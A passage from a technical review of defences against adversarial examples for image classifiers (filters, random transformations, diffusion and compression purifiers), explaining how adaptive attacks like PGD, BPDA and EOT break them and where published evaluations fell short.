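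However, all these perturbations were made against the classifier without a filter, so the result applies to PGD when nothing stops it from using fine detail. The ℓ∞ budget does not require fine detail, as the uniform change in the JPEG example shows. An attacker who computes gradients through the blur will look for perturbations that survive it, and experiments are needed to find out whether enough of these exist.

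Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment on ImageNet-style photographs, placing a filter in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacking at a budget of 4/255. The mean and Gaussian filters used 5 × 5 windows, and the Gaussian filter also added a little noise. JPEG was set to quality 20. Clean accuracy is measured on images that the unfiltered network classifies correctly. The other columns give the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

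| Filter | Clean accuracy | PGD on the network alone | Attack through the same filter | Attack through a diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Mean | 87.0% | 31.4% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian | 89.0% | 32.8% | 100% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 89.4% | 19.4% | not tested | 82.2% |

Against ordinary PGD, the filters seem to block at least two-thirds of attacks. But when the attack accounts for the mean or Gaussian filter, it succeeds on every image. Many perturbations therefore survive a 5 × 5 average, even at this small budget. The high-frequency pattern is specific to attacks on unfiltered networks and is not a general property of adversarial perturbations.

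Perturbations built through the mean filter fooled the unfiltered network only 51.4% of the time and the network behind JPEG compression 35.8% of the time. Each filter changes the image somewhat differently, so a perturbation tuned to one may not work against another.

Perturbations built through a diffusion purifier transferred much better. They fooled the network behind the mean and Gaussian filters more often than the network with no filter. The attacker in this experiment, by Wang and colleagues, needed access to the classifier but not to the filter. This weakens Cha and colleagues' case for testing purifiers only against attackers who don't know about them. They argue that a company offering image recognition online can keep its purifier private, and that an attacker who had obtained it would already have broken into the company's systems.

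### How filters respond to small changes

Wang and colleagues also mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in general. They first purified an image, averaging ten runs if the purifier was random. They then changed every colour value by +16 or −16 at random, on the 0–255 scale, purified the result and recorded how far each output value had moved. After five rounds, they sorted the output values into three groups:

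- A "purified" value never moved by more than 2.
- A "smooth" value always moved by more than 2 and always in the same direction, although the change to the input at that point had varied.
- A "sensitive" value did anything else, which means that an attacker may still be able to control it.

Wang and colleagues found that few values were purified, although most would be if purifiers restored the original image. Purifiers more often produced smooth values, so they redirected the perturbation instead of reversing it. Stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive values.

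With a 5 × 5 mean filter, about 94% of the values would count as sensitive, about 6% as purified and almost none as smooth, away from the edges of the image and from pure black or white. These expected shares follow from the probabilities of 25 coin tosses. They describe responses to random changes, which largely cancel in the average. Coordinated changes from an attacker would move the output further.

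The maps also showed that the mean, Gaussian and JPEG filters change clean images very little, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. Small changes help a filter preserve clean accuracy, but they also make the identity a good approximation of the filter in a BPDA attack. Wang and colleagues used the identity to build an attack on a diffusion purifier. The perturbations fooled the network protected by the mean filter 77.6% of the time and the network protected by DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, 15.8% of the time.

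## Random transformations

A fixed filter gives little protection once the attacker accounts for it when computing the perturbation. Defenders therefore apply a new random transformation to each input, so that an attacker who knows the procedure still cannot know which version of the image the classifier will receive.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, argued that iterative attacks fit their perturbations so closely to one network that a slight change to the image can undo them. Their defence takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. For each image, it draws a size s between 299 and 330, resizes the image to s × s, and pads it with zeros to 331 × 331 pixels, with the image in a random position. There are 332 − s possible positions in each direction, so the total number of patterns is

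33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528.

The classifier needs no retraining. On 5,000 ImageNet images that the undefended networks all classified correctly, accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3%.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence against three attackers. The first did not know about the defence, the second prepared for one fixed pattern, and the third prepared for 21 patterns at once. The table gives the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 network, with FGSM budgets on the 0–255 scale.

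| Attack | Unaware | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defence appears to work best against the two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, so they tend to leave the image just across the decision boundary, where almost any change can bring it back. In one test, enlarging the attacked images from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. FGSM is a cruder attack, but it perturbs the image by the full amount allowed, and more of its perturbations remained effective against the defence.

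The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns but called it "computationally impossible".

### Pixel deflection

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, change only about 0.1% of the pixels. Their purifier works as follows:

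1. Compute a map of where the object probably is, using the classifier's five most likely classes in case the top one is wrong.
2. Draw a random pixel. The more likely it is to belong to the object, the more likely the purifier is to skip it.
3. Otherwise, replace it with a random pixel from a small square around it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, usually 100.
5. Write the image as a sum of wavelets, soft-threshold the coefficients and turn the result back into an image.

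The purifier replaces pixels more often in the background because attacks spread their changes over the whole image, while the classifier relies mostly on the object. The last step removes part of the perturbation and some of the noise added by replacing pixels.

Prakash and colleagues tested the purifier with ResNet-50 on ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. With a majority vote over ten draws, accuracy on clean images was 98.9%. The purifier raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5% under FGSM and from 4.8% to 98.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Without the wavelet step, accuracy under FGSM was still 79.7%, so most of the gain under that attack came from replacing the pixels.

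The researchers called these attacks white-box because the attacker knew about the classifier, but not about the purifier. They expected the pixel replacement to stop better-informed attackers because it has no gradient. They left out PGD, saying it did not scale well to large images.

### One perturbation for every draw

A small example shows how an attacker can handle a random transformation without knowing its outcome. An image has three pixels in a row, and a linear classifier gives them the weights 3, 2 and −1. Before classifying the image, the system tosses a coin to decide whether to mirror it. The clean image is symmetric, so it scores 0.3 whether or not it is mirrored, and a positive score is correct. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

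Mirroring swaps the outer pixels, so their effective weights become −1, 2 and 3.

| Perturbation | Made for | Score if not mirrored | Score if mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | no mirroring | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | mirroring | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | the average | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each of the first two perturbations fools the system on half the draws and makes it more secure on the other half. The average of the two gradients is (1, 2, 1), so an attacker using EOT lowers all three pixels, which fools the system every time. Each score falls by 0.4, whereas it would fall by 0.6 if the attacker knew the result of the coin toss.

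Sometimes no perturbation within the budget works on every draw. This would happen in the example if the middle weight were 0, because lowering all three pixels would then reduce each score by only 0.2. The attacker could still fool the classifier on one of the two draws, which may be enough if they can resubmit the image. A perturbation that works on 10% of draws has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

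With thousands of patterns, the attacker can estimate the average gradient from a random sample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* did this against random resizing and padding. Accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), even when an attack counted as successful only if the system misclassified the image on all ten random draws. The 21-pattern attack had left accuracy at 32.8%, despite a larger perturbation budget, because its perturbations overfitted to those patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by drawing new patterns at every step.

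Pixel deflection did no better. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255, using PGD with BPDA for the pixel replacement. Their targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time, counting an image as a success only if the system put it in the target class on at least nine out of ten random draws.

### The cost of disagreeing gradients

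The number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary, not on how many patterns exist. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel has mean m and standard deviation s over the draws. The average of k independent draws has a standard deviation of s/√k. For the attacker to get the sign right about 98% of the time, the mean has to be two standard deviations from zero, which requires

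k = 4(s/m)².

If s is twice m, 16 draws per step are enough. If s is ten times m, the attacker needs 400 draws per step, or 400,000 gradients for a 1,000-step attack.

But the attacker does not have to get every sign right at every step. PGD with small steps and one draw per step also averages over the draws, because wrong moves in different steps tend to cancel out. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used this attack in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* to test whether EOT had been necessary. The earlier attack on random resizing and padding had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. Theirs fooled the system on every image with 200 steps of one draw each, which can cover at most 1.6% of the 12,528 patterns. Against a defence that rotates images by up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each did as well as 10 steps with five.

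EOT starts to help when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to pixels between 0 and 1, and allowed the attacker to compute 1,000 gradients per image. Attacks aimed at a particular class succeeded 40.3% of the time when they took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each step, and 34.8% of the time when they took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

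### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, responded to such attacks by adding far more randomness. For each input, their defence, BaRT, randomly chooses which transformations to apply, their order and their settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirls, noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among the groups of transformations BaRT uses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Choosing five of 25 transformations in order gives about 6.4 million sequences, before counting variations in their settings.

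Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work and tested perturbations as large as ε = 32 on the 0–255 scale. A post on NVIDIA's developer site gives the accuracy under attack as 57.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was in the top five. The attacks averaged over as many as 40 draws of the random transformations.

The weak point of these tests was BPDA. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used its gradient in place of the real one. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, because the original code was not available, and trained it on Imagenette. They compared several ways of computing the gradient at ε = 16/255, using PGD with EOT:

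| Gradient | Nearly all transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The imitation networks did worse than the identity function, which ignores the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop can move parts of a 224 × 224 image much further. Errors also build up because the gradient passes through several of these networks in a row.

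Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this type. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and searched automatically for the settings that gave the highest accuracy under attack. On Imagenette, this defence kept 70.8% accuracy under ordinary EOT but only 6.3% under their own attack.

The difference came mostly from variance. For an idealised smooth, convex problem, the attacker's error after T steps shrinks roughly as

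1/T + σ/√T,

where σ measures the spread of the gradients. When the second term dominates, halving σ lets the attacker reach the same error in a quarter of the steps. Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes with this in mind:

- They averaged the network's raw class scores over the draws and then computed a single loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one. EOT computes a separate loss for every draw and averages those.
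- They gave more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, which carry information past some of its layers. This part varied less between draws.
- They combined several running averages of past gradients, so one misleading draw had less influence.

The running averages alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes alone reduced it to 51%. AutoAttack left accuracy at 85.5%, even when combined with EOT. It usually stops as soon as it finds a misclassified image, but a random defence may classify the same image correctly on another run.

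On CIFAR-10, the same type of defence kept 29.9% accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Adding adversarial training raised this to 41.3%, below the 45.3% of adversarial training without random transformations. On Imagenette, the combination reached only 8.7%, against 37.1% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy levels off only after more than 1,000 steps of the new attack, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps during training, so the network trained against a weak version of it.

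### Robustness and invariance

Strong random transformations make images harder to classify, so defenders usually retrain the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection. A classifier F is invariant to the transformations if

F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every input x and every transformation t that the system may draw. If this holds for all inputs, including attacked ones, the defended system always gives the same answer as F alone. The two then have exactly the same adversarial examples.

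They illustrate the less extreme cases with a single number x. It has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the classifier looks only at its sign. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to make up for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the remaining randomness. With σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5, their formulas give:

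| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence adds noise and falls back to its old value as the classifier becomes invariant to that noise. They prove that in this setting more invariance always means less robustness. The middle column is even stronger evidence against the defence, because it shows that the noise never raises accuracy under attack. The noise only makes the system misclassify many inputs before any attack, and the inputs it still classifies correctly are the easier ones.

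They found the same pattern on Imagenette with a reduced version of BaRT that applied up to six transformations. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Retraining on random transformations could still help, despite this argument. In the three-pixel example with a middle weight of 0, a classifier retrained to treat an image and its mirror image alike might replace the weights (3, 0, −1) with (1, 0, 1). The attacker could then lower the score by at most 0.2 instead of 0.4. This gain comes from the new weights, and the coin toss adds nothing to it. Retraining may also account for part of the 29.9% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

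In a blog post on the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands for recognising spoken keywords, and choosing between them at random. The attacker would then have to defeat all the parts, while the model could still do well on each one. In their paper, they also suggest looking for defences whose randomness affects only adversarial inputs.

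### Filters trained to disagree

DRIFT, a defence that Guesmi and Shafique proposed in 2025, picks one of four small filters at random for each input and places it in front of an existing classifier. Each filter passes the image through two layers of 3 × 3 convolutions and adds the result to the image. Only the filters are trained, and they are trained to preserve the correct class, resist perturbations made for the bare classifier, and have gradients that point in different directions from one another.

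Guesmi and Shafique measure the agreement between two filters by the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients g₁ and g₂,

Γ = (g₁ · g₂)² / (‖g₁‖² ‖g₂‖²).

Γ is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The paper argues that if Γ is small, a perturbation made for one filter rarely works on another. In its tests with ResNet-v2 at ε = 4/255, accuracy was between 58% and 66% when the perturbation was made for one filter and the system used another.

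However, an attacker can prepare for all the filters at once. In the mirror example, the gradients (3, 2, −1) and (−1, 2, 3) have a Γ of only 0.02, yet one perturbation fools the system on both draws. Suppose four filters have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can perturb the input along the average gradient and get half the effect on each filter that they would get by targeting that filter alone. If the loss is roughly linear, using four such filters instead of one therefore only doubles the budget the attacker needs.

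Guesmi and Shafique attacked DRIFT with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255, and tested BaRT with five transformations in the same way.

| Network | DRIFT, clean | DRIFT, BPDA and EOT | DRIFT, EOT only | BaRT, clean | BaRT, BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 84.7% | 60.2% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 6.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 81.0% | 53.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 11.2% |
| DeiT-S | 82.4% | 57.2% | 48.2% | 74.1% | 5.2% |
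| ViT-B/16 | 80.5% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 68.8% | 7.3% |

AutoAttack lowered BaRT's accuracy on ResNet-v2 to 0%. DRIFT did much better and took 0.4 milliseconds per image, but the 60.2% overstates its robustness. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so BPDA with the identity discards useful gradient information, and EOT without BPDA is the stronger attack on all four networks. AutoAttack with EOT lowered DRIFT's accuracy on ResNet-v2 to 50.1%.

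These attacks used five draws per step. On ViT-B/16, Guesmi and Shafique also tried more:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. Since there are only four filters, an attacker could compute all four gradients at each step and average them exactly. This would take less computation than five random draws, which miss about one of the four filters on average. Guesmi and Shafique report no such attack, nor one that combines EOT with the loss and running averages that Sitawarin and colleagues used. Those changes lowered accuracy on the earlier defence from 70.8% to 6.3%.

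Guesmi and Shafique found that DRIFT's gradients closely match the change in the loss after small steps, so the gradients are not simply wrong. When they trained the filters without the terms that make the gradients disagree, accuracy under adaptive PGD on ResNet-v2 fell from 53.8% to 3.7%. Nearly all the measured robustness therefore depends on disagreement, which can make adversarial examples rarer but also makes them harder to find with a few draws per step. The drop from 57.6% to 38.6% on ViT-B/16 shows that this difficulty in finding them accounts for a good part of the measured robustness.

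The comparison with adversarial training is also weak. Guesmi and Shafique's adversarially trained ResNet-v2 kept 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% at the same budget. DRIFT's 38.6% on ViT-B/16, with 20 draws per step, is already below that average.

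## Learned purifiers that run once

The filters in DRIFT are small trained networks that alter an image only slightly. A larger network can learn to do all of the purification in a single pass. Attackers who knew the defence quickly broke the early networks of this kind. Newer ones are based on image generators, and one way of using them has a mathematical guarantee.

### Autoencoders and guided denoisers

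An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained autoencoders on clean images, expecting them to move slightly altered images back towards clean ones. MagNet rejects an input if the autoencoder reproduces it badly, or if the reproduction changes the classifier's probabilities too much. Otherwise, it classifies the reproduction. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker did not know the autoencoders' parameters, and proposed training several and choosing one at random.

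Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet later that year. They trained their own autoencoders, built perturbations that fooled the classifier behind all of them, and relied on those perturbations transferring to MagNet. The attack succeeded on nearly every image, with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Keeping the parameters secret did not help, because a perturbation that gets through several autoencoders usually gets through another one trained the same way.

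Liao, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a denoiser on pairs of clean and attacked images. They found that when the denoiser was trained to match the clean image pixel by pixel, the classifier amplified the small errors that remained. The example with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01 shows how this can happen. If the denoiser leaves an error of 0.016 in every pixel and the signs of the errors are random, the score typically moves by 0.016. If each error instead has the opposite sign to its weight, as the remains of a perturbation would, the score falls by 1.6, from 1.5 to −0.1, and the class changes. Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to make the classifier respond to the denoised image as it does to the clean one.

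Their denoiser won the 2017 competition in which random resizing and padding came second, but the attackers there could not inspect the defences. Athalye and Carlini had access to both the denoiser and the classifier, which form one differentiable network. They ran PGD through both and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 4/255.

### Adding noise and removing it once

A denoiser trained on attacked images may learn only the habits of one attack. Diffusion purifiers first cover the perturbation with random noise and then remove both. The noisy image is

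x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n,

where n is Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the purifier adds more noise. A network estimates the noise as n̂, and solving the equation for x gives a one-step estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (x′ − √(1 − a) · n̂)/√a.

At a = 0.75, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 25 times the attacker's change of 0.02 per pixel in the 10,000-pixel example. But the noise alone does not hide the attack, because random changes to the pixels largely cancel in the score. The noise typically moves the score by 0.5, while the scaled-down perturbation still lowers it by 1.7, so the network has to remove most of the remaining perturbation.

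Removing a lot of noise in one step gives a blurry image, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and a network trained to minimise squared error predicts their average. DiffPure avoids this by removing the noise in many small steps, running the network for each one.

Consistency distillation trains a network, the student, to reach the end of that process in one step. An ordinary diffusion model, the teacher, moves a noisy image a short way along its path towards a clean one, and the student learns to give the same output for the image before and after the move. At the end of the path, where almost no noise is left, the student must return its input unchanged. Because its outputs at neighbouring points are trained to match, the student gradually learns to produce the clean image from noisier points further back along the path.

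### OSCP and DBLP

Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea in a purifier called OSCP, described in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*. OSCP starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that works on a compressed version of the image called the latent. An encoder produces the latent z, the student denoises it, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

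Ordinary distillation teaches the student to remove only random noise. Lei and colleagues therefore add a perturbation δ that fools a ResNet-50 classifier, and train the student on

√a · z + √(1 − a) · (n + δ).

In a real attack, the purifier adds noise to the attacked latent, so the perturbation enters as √a · δ instead. At a = 0.75, the student would train on half of the perturbation but receive 87% of it in use.

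*DBLP* changes the formula to close this gap. If A is the value of a at which purification starts, the perturbation's share in training is

A(1 − a)/(√a(1 − A)).

With A = 0.75, the share is 0.87 at the start, the same as when the purifier is used. It falls to 0.32 at a = 0.9 and to 0 at the clean end, so the path runs from a noisy attacked image to a clean one. This works only if A is the value of a when purification starts. If A were the value at the end of the full noise schedule, which is close to 0, the training data would contain almost no perturbation. DBLP's formulas do not specify which is meant.

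Both purifiers also give the student an outline of the objects in the attacked image, so that the student does not change their shape. OSCP uses a standard edge detector, while DBLP combines outlines from several blurred copies. Edge detectors make yes-or-no decisions that have no useful gradient, so an attacker would probably need BPDA for this part.

The speed gain is large, although published timings differ a good deal. The table gives seconds per ImageNet image. Its last column comes from *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster multi-step purifier that runs in 29 steps.

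| Purifier | Lei and colleagues | *DBLP* | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 11 | 53 | 4.1 |
| NADD | – | – | 1.1 |
| OSCP | 0.1 | 0.8 | – |
| DBLP | – | 0.2 | – |

Image sizes, step counts and graphics cards varied, so only figures within the same column are comparable. OSCP was about 110 times as fast as DiffPure in one comparison and 66 times as fast in the other.

### Attacks on the bare classifier

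The reported robustness looks even more impressive than the speed. All the results below are for ImageNet, and the first three columns are for ResNet-50. The Diff-PGD attack uses a diffusion model while building the perturbation. The DiffPure figures come from Lei and colleagues.

| Purifier | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Diff-PGD, 8/255 | Diff-PGD, 8/255, on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 75.8% | 73.0% | 53.8% | 16.6% |
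| OSCP | 77.6% | 74.2% | 59.0% | 34.1% |
| DBLP | 78.0% | 74.8% | 63.0% | 38.2% |

Adversarially trained models average only 46.7% in Bunzel's comparison, so 74% would be a breakthrough against an attack on the purifier and classifier together, but several details suggest that this attack did not target both. Lei and colleagues define it as maximising the classifier's loss, with no purifier in the formula. In tests on three other networks, they list an attack success rate of 100% beside a defended accuracy of 72% to 78%, which is possible only if they measured the attack's success without the purifier. They also give DiffPure 73.0% under AutoAttack, whereas *DBLP* lists 44.4% for it, on a different classifier.

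Doubling the budget made no difference either. In a smaller test at 8/255, OSCP kept 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. This makes sense if AutoAttack stopped as soon as it had fooled the undefended classifier, leaving images that a slight change can return to the correct class. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that converting AutoAttack's images to ordinary RGB values restored accuracy to 38%, and that a simple anti-aliasing filter restored it to 56%.

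The parts of OSCP designed to resist attacks also contribute little in these tests. On 500 images under PGD, accuracy was 75.0% with the full system and 72.4% with an off-the-shelf consistency model without adversarial training or outlines, a difference of 13 images.

*DBLP* does not specify whether PGD and AutoAttack went through its purifier, but its results are so close to OSCP's that it probably used the same setting. On CIFAR-10, it reports 58.4% under an ℓ∞ attack, against 42.2% for DiffPure and 70.7% for an adversarially trained network.

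Lei and colleagues present Diff-PGD as their adaptive attack. It is clearly stronger than the other attacks, but they ran only ten steps and do not say whether its gradients passed through OSCP itself. They left out EOT because the student network is deterministic, but the purifier draws random noise before the student runs. They fixed the random seed in their experiments, whereas testing a deployed system that drew new noise for each image would require EOT. The accuracy of either purifier against an attacker who differentiates through all of it and averages over the noise is therefore unknown.

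### Short and long gradient paths

A one-step purifier would at least be faster to attack properly than a multi-step one. Suppose an attacker takes 1,000 PGD steps with 20 noise draws per step, and each gradient takes three times as long as a forward pass. At Lei and colleagues' timings, the attack would take 100 minutes per image against OSCP and more than seven days per image against DiffPure. An attacker also has to store or recompute the results of every step of a multi-step purifier, and the gradients may vanish or explode during backpropagation.

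In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short purifier is really less robust or only appears to be. They applied JPEG compression to each image up to 50 times in a row and attacked with PGD at 8/255, using a differentiable version of JPEG. In some runs, the attacker computed gradients through fewer or more rounds of compression than the defence used.

| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy |
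|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on how many rounds of compression the attacker's gradient passed through. The 49 extra rounds added less than two points of robustness, but they made the exact gradient nearly useless. An attacker who knows this can compute the gradient through fewer rounds than the defence runs.

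Diffusion purifiers change the image far more than repeated JPEG compression does, so their extra steps may bring a real benefit. Räber and colleagues attacked a nine-step diffusion purifier, which was short enough to compute the gradient through the whole defence. They started with 64 correctly classified images and ran 100 PGD steps with EOT at 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, and only 14.1% of the images stayed correctly classified at every step. Even this small test took two days on two A100 graphics cards.

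Nguyen and colleagues also mention full gradients as a benefit of using fewer steps. Their 29-step purifier reaches 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, by their report, which is about two points above the best earlier diffusion purifier but below the average adversarially trained model. This result is another reason to doubt that a one-step purifier reaches 74% under a comparable attack. Räber and colleagues considered OSCP for larger experiments, but its developers had not released the trained weights.

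### The missing gradient in CLIPure

An evaluation that leaves out part of a defence cannot show that the defence works, even if the defence involves little computation. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. CLIP, the network it uses, turns images and captions into vectors, called embeddings, and picks the class whose caption embedding is closest in direction to the image's. CLIPure takes ten gradient steps on the image's embedding before this comparison, so it is not strictly one-pass. One version, CLIPure-Cos, moves the embedding towards that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a." and takes only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of embeddings.

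In a revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues explain that the high accuracies they first reported for CLIPure-Cos were wrong. Those figures were 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, both under AutoAttack. Each purification step is a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. The software computes this only if the `create_graph` setting is on, and they had left it off, so AutoAttack lacked the gradient from the purified embedding back to the image.

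They re-tested both versions at 8/255. Under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%. CLIPure-Diff averaged about 59% over 13 datasets under the same attack, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. The revised paper still contains an old table and a summary that contradict this last result. The table gives both versions more than 93% under BPDA, and the summary calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust".

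Zhang and colleagues also worked out why CLIPure-Cos kept its high clean accuracy. Each step is perpendicular to the current embedding and so large that it turns the embedding a long way, and the next step turns it back. After ten steps, an even number, the embedding points in roughly its original direction, so the purifier has done almost nothing. This fits the results under Square Attack, where CLIPure-Cos and plain CLIP both average 3.6%.

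The original results contained a warning sign. On a dataset of car photographs, CLIPure-Diff scored 65.9% at a budget of 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255, even though a larger budget can only help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to randomness. They now attribute it mainly to the missing gradient, and say that a gradient-free attack would have revealed the problem.

### Realistic reconstructions

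Learned compression can also serve as a one-pass purifier. An encoder network reduces an image to a small set of rounded numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Developers can train the system for low distortion, so that each rebuilt image stays close to its original, or for realism, so that the rebuilt images as a group look like natural ones. A decoder trained for realism may generate new leaf texture to replace detail that the encoder discarded.

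Räber and colleagues suspected that realism makes these systems harder to attack. Unrealistic reconstructions contain artefacts that can confuse the classifier, while the details invented in realistic ones may cover any remaining perturbation. They tested this on ImageNet with several compression systems. CRDR is the most informative because its realism setting can be adjusted within the same network. HiFiC is a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, and ELIC is trained for low distortion.

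Each system was attacked in several ways. The simplest attack ignored the compression, and another ran PGD through the whole system. Two more used BPDA, replacing the compression in the backward pass with either the identity or a small network trained to imitate it. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50 under perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Compression | Clean | PGD, classifier only | PGD, whole system | BPDA, identity | BPDA, imitation network |
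|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD through the whole system did not lower its accuracy, and replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers had about the same effect. When the attack used the imitation network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

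For CRDR, the exact gradient worked better than either substitute at this budget, so masking is not the main reason for its robustness. But these attacks took only ten steps, or 100 with the imitation network. Räber and colleagues also ran PGD for longer on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
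| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

The longer attack nearly halved the accuracy of the high-realism version. That version remained more accurate than the low-realism one, partly because low-realism images are harder to classify even without an attack. Realism still helped after allowing for this, as 31% of correct answers stayed correct after 400 steps with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism. At 8/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 6.5% with high realism and 1.5% with low realism.

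Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism. They measured how unevenly the loss changes around attacked images and found a standard deviation of 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism did not make the loss surface rougher. But both figures are about six times the bare classifier's 0.05, which suggests that compression itself causes some masking.

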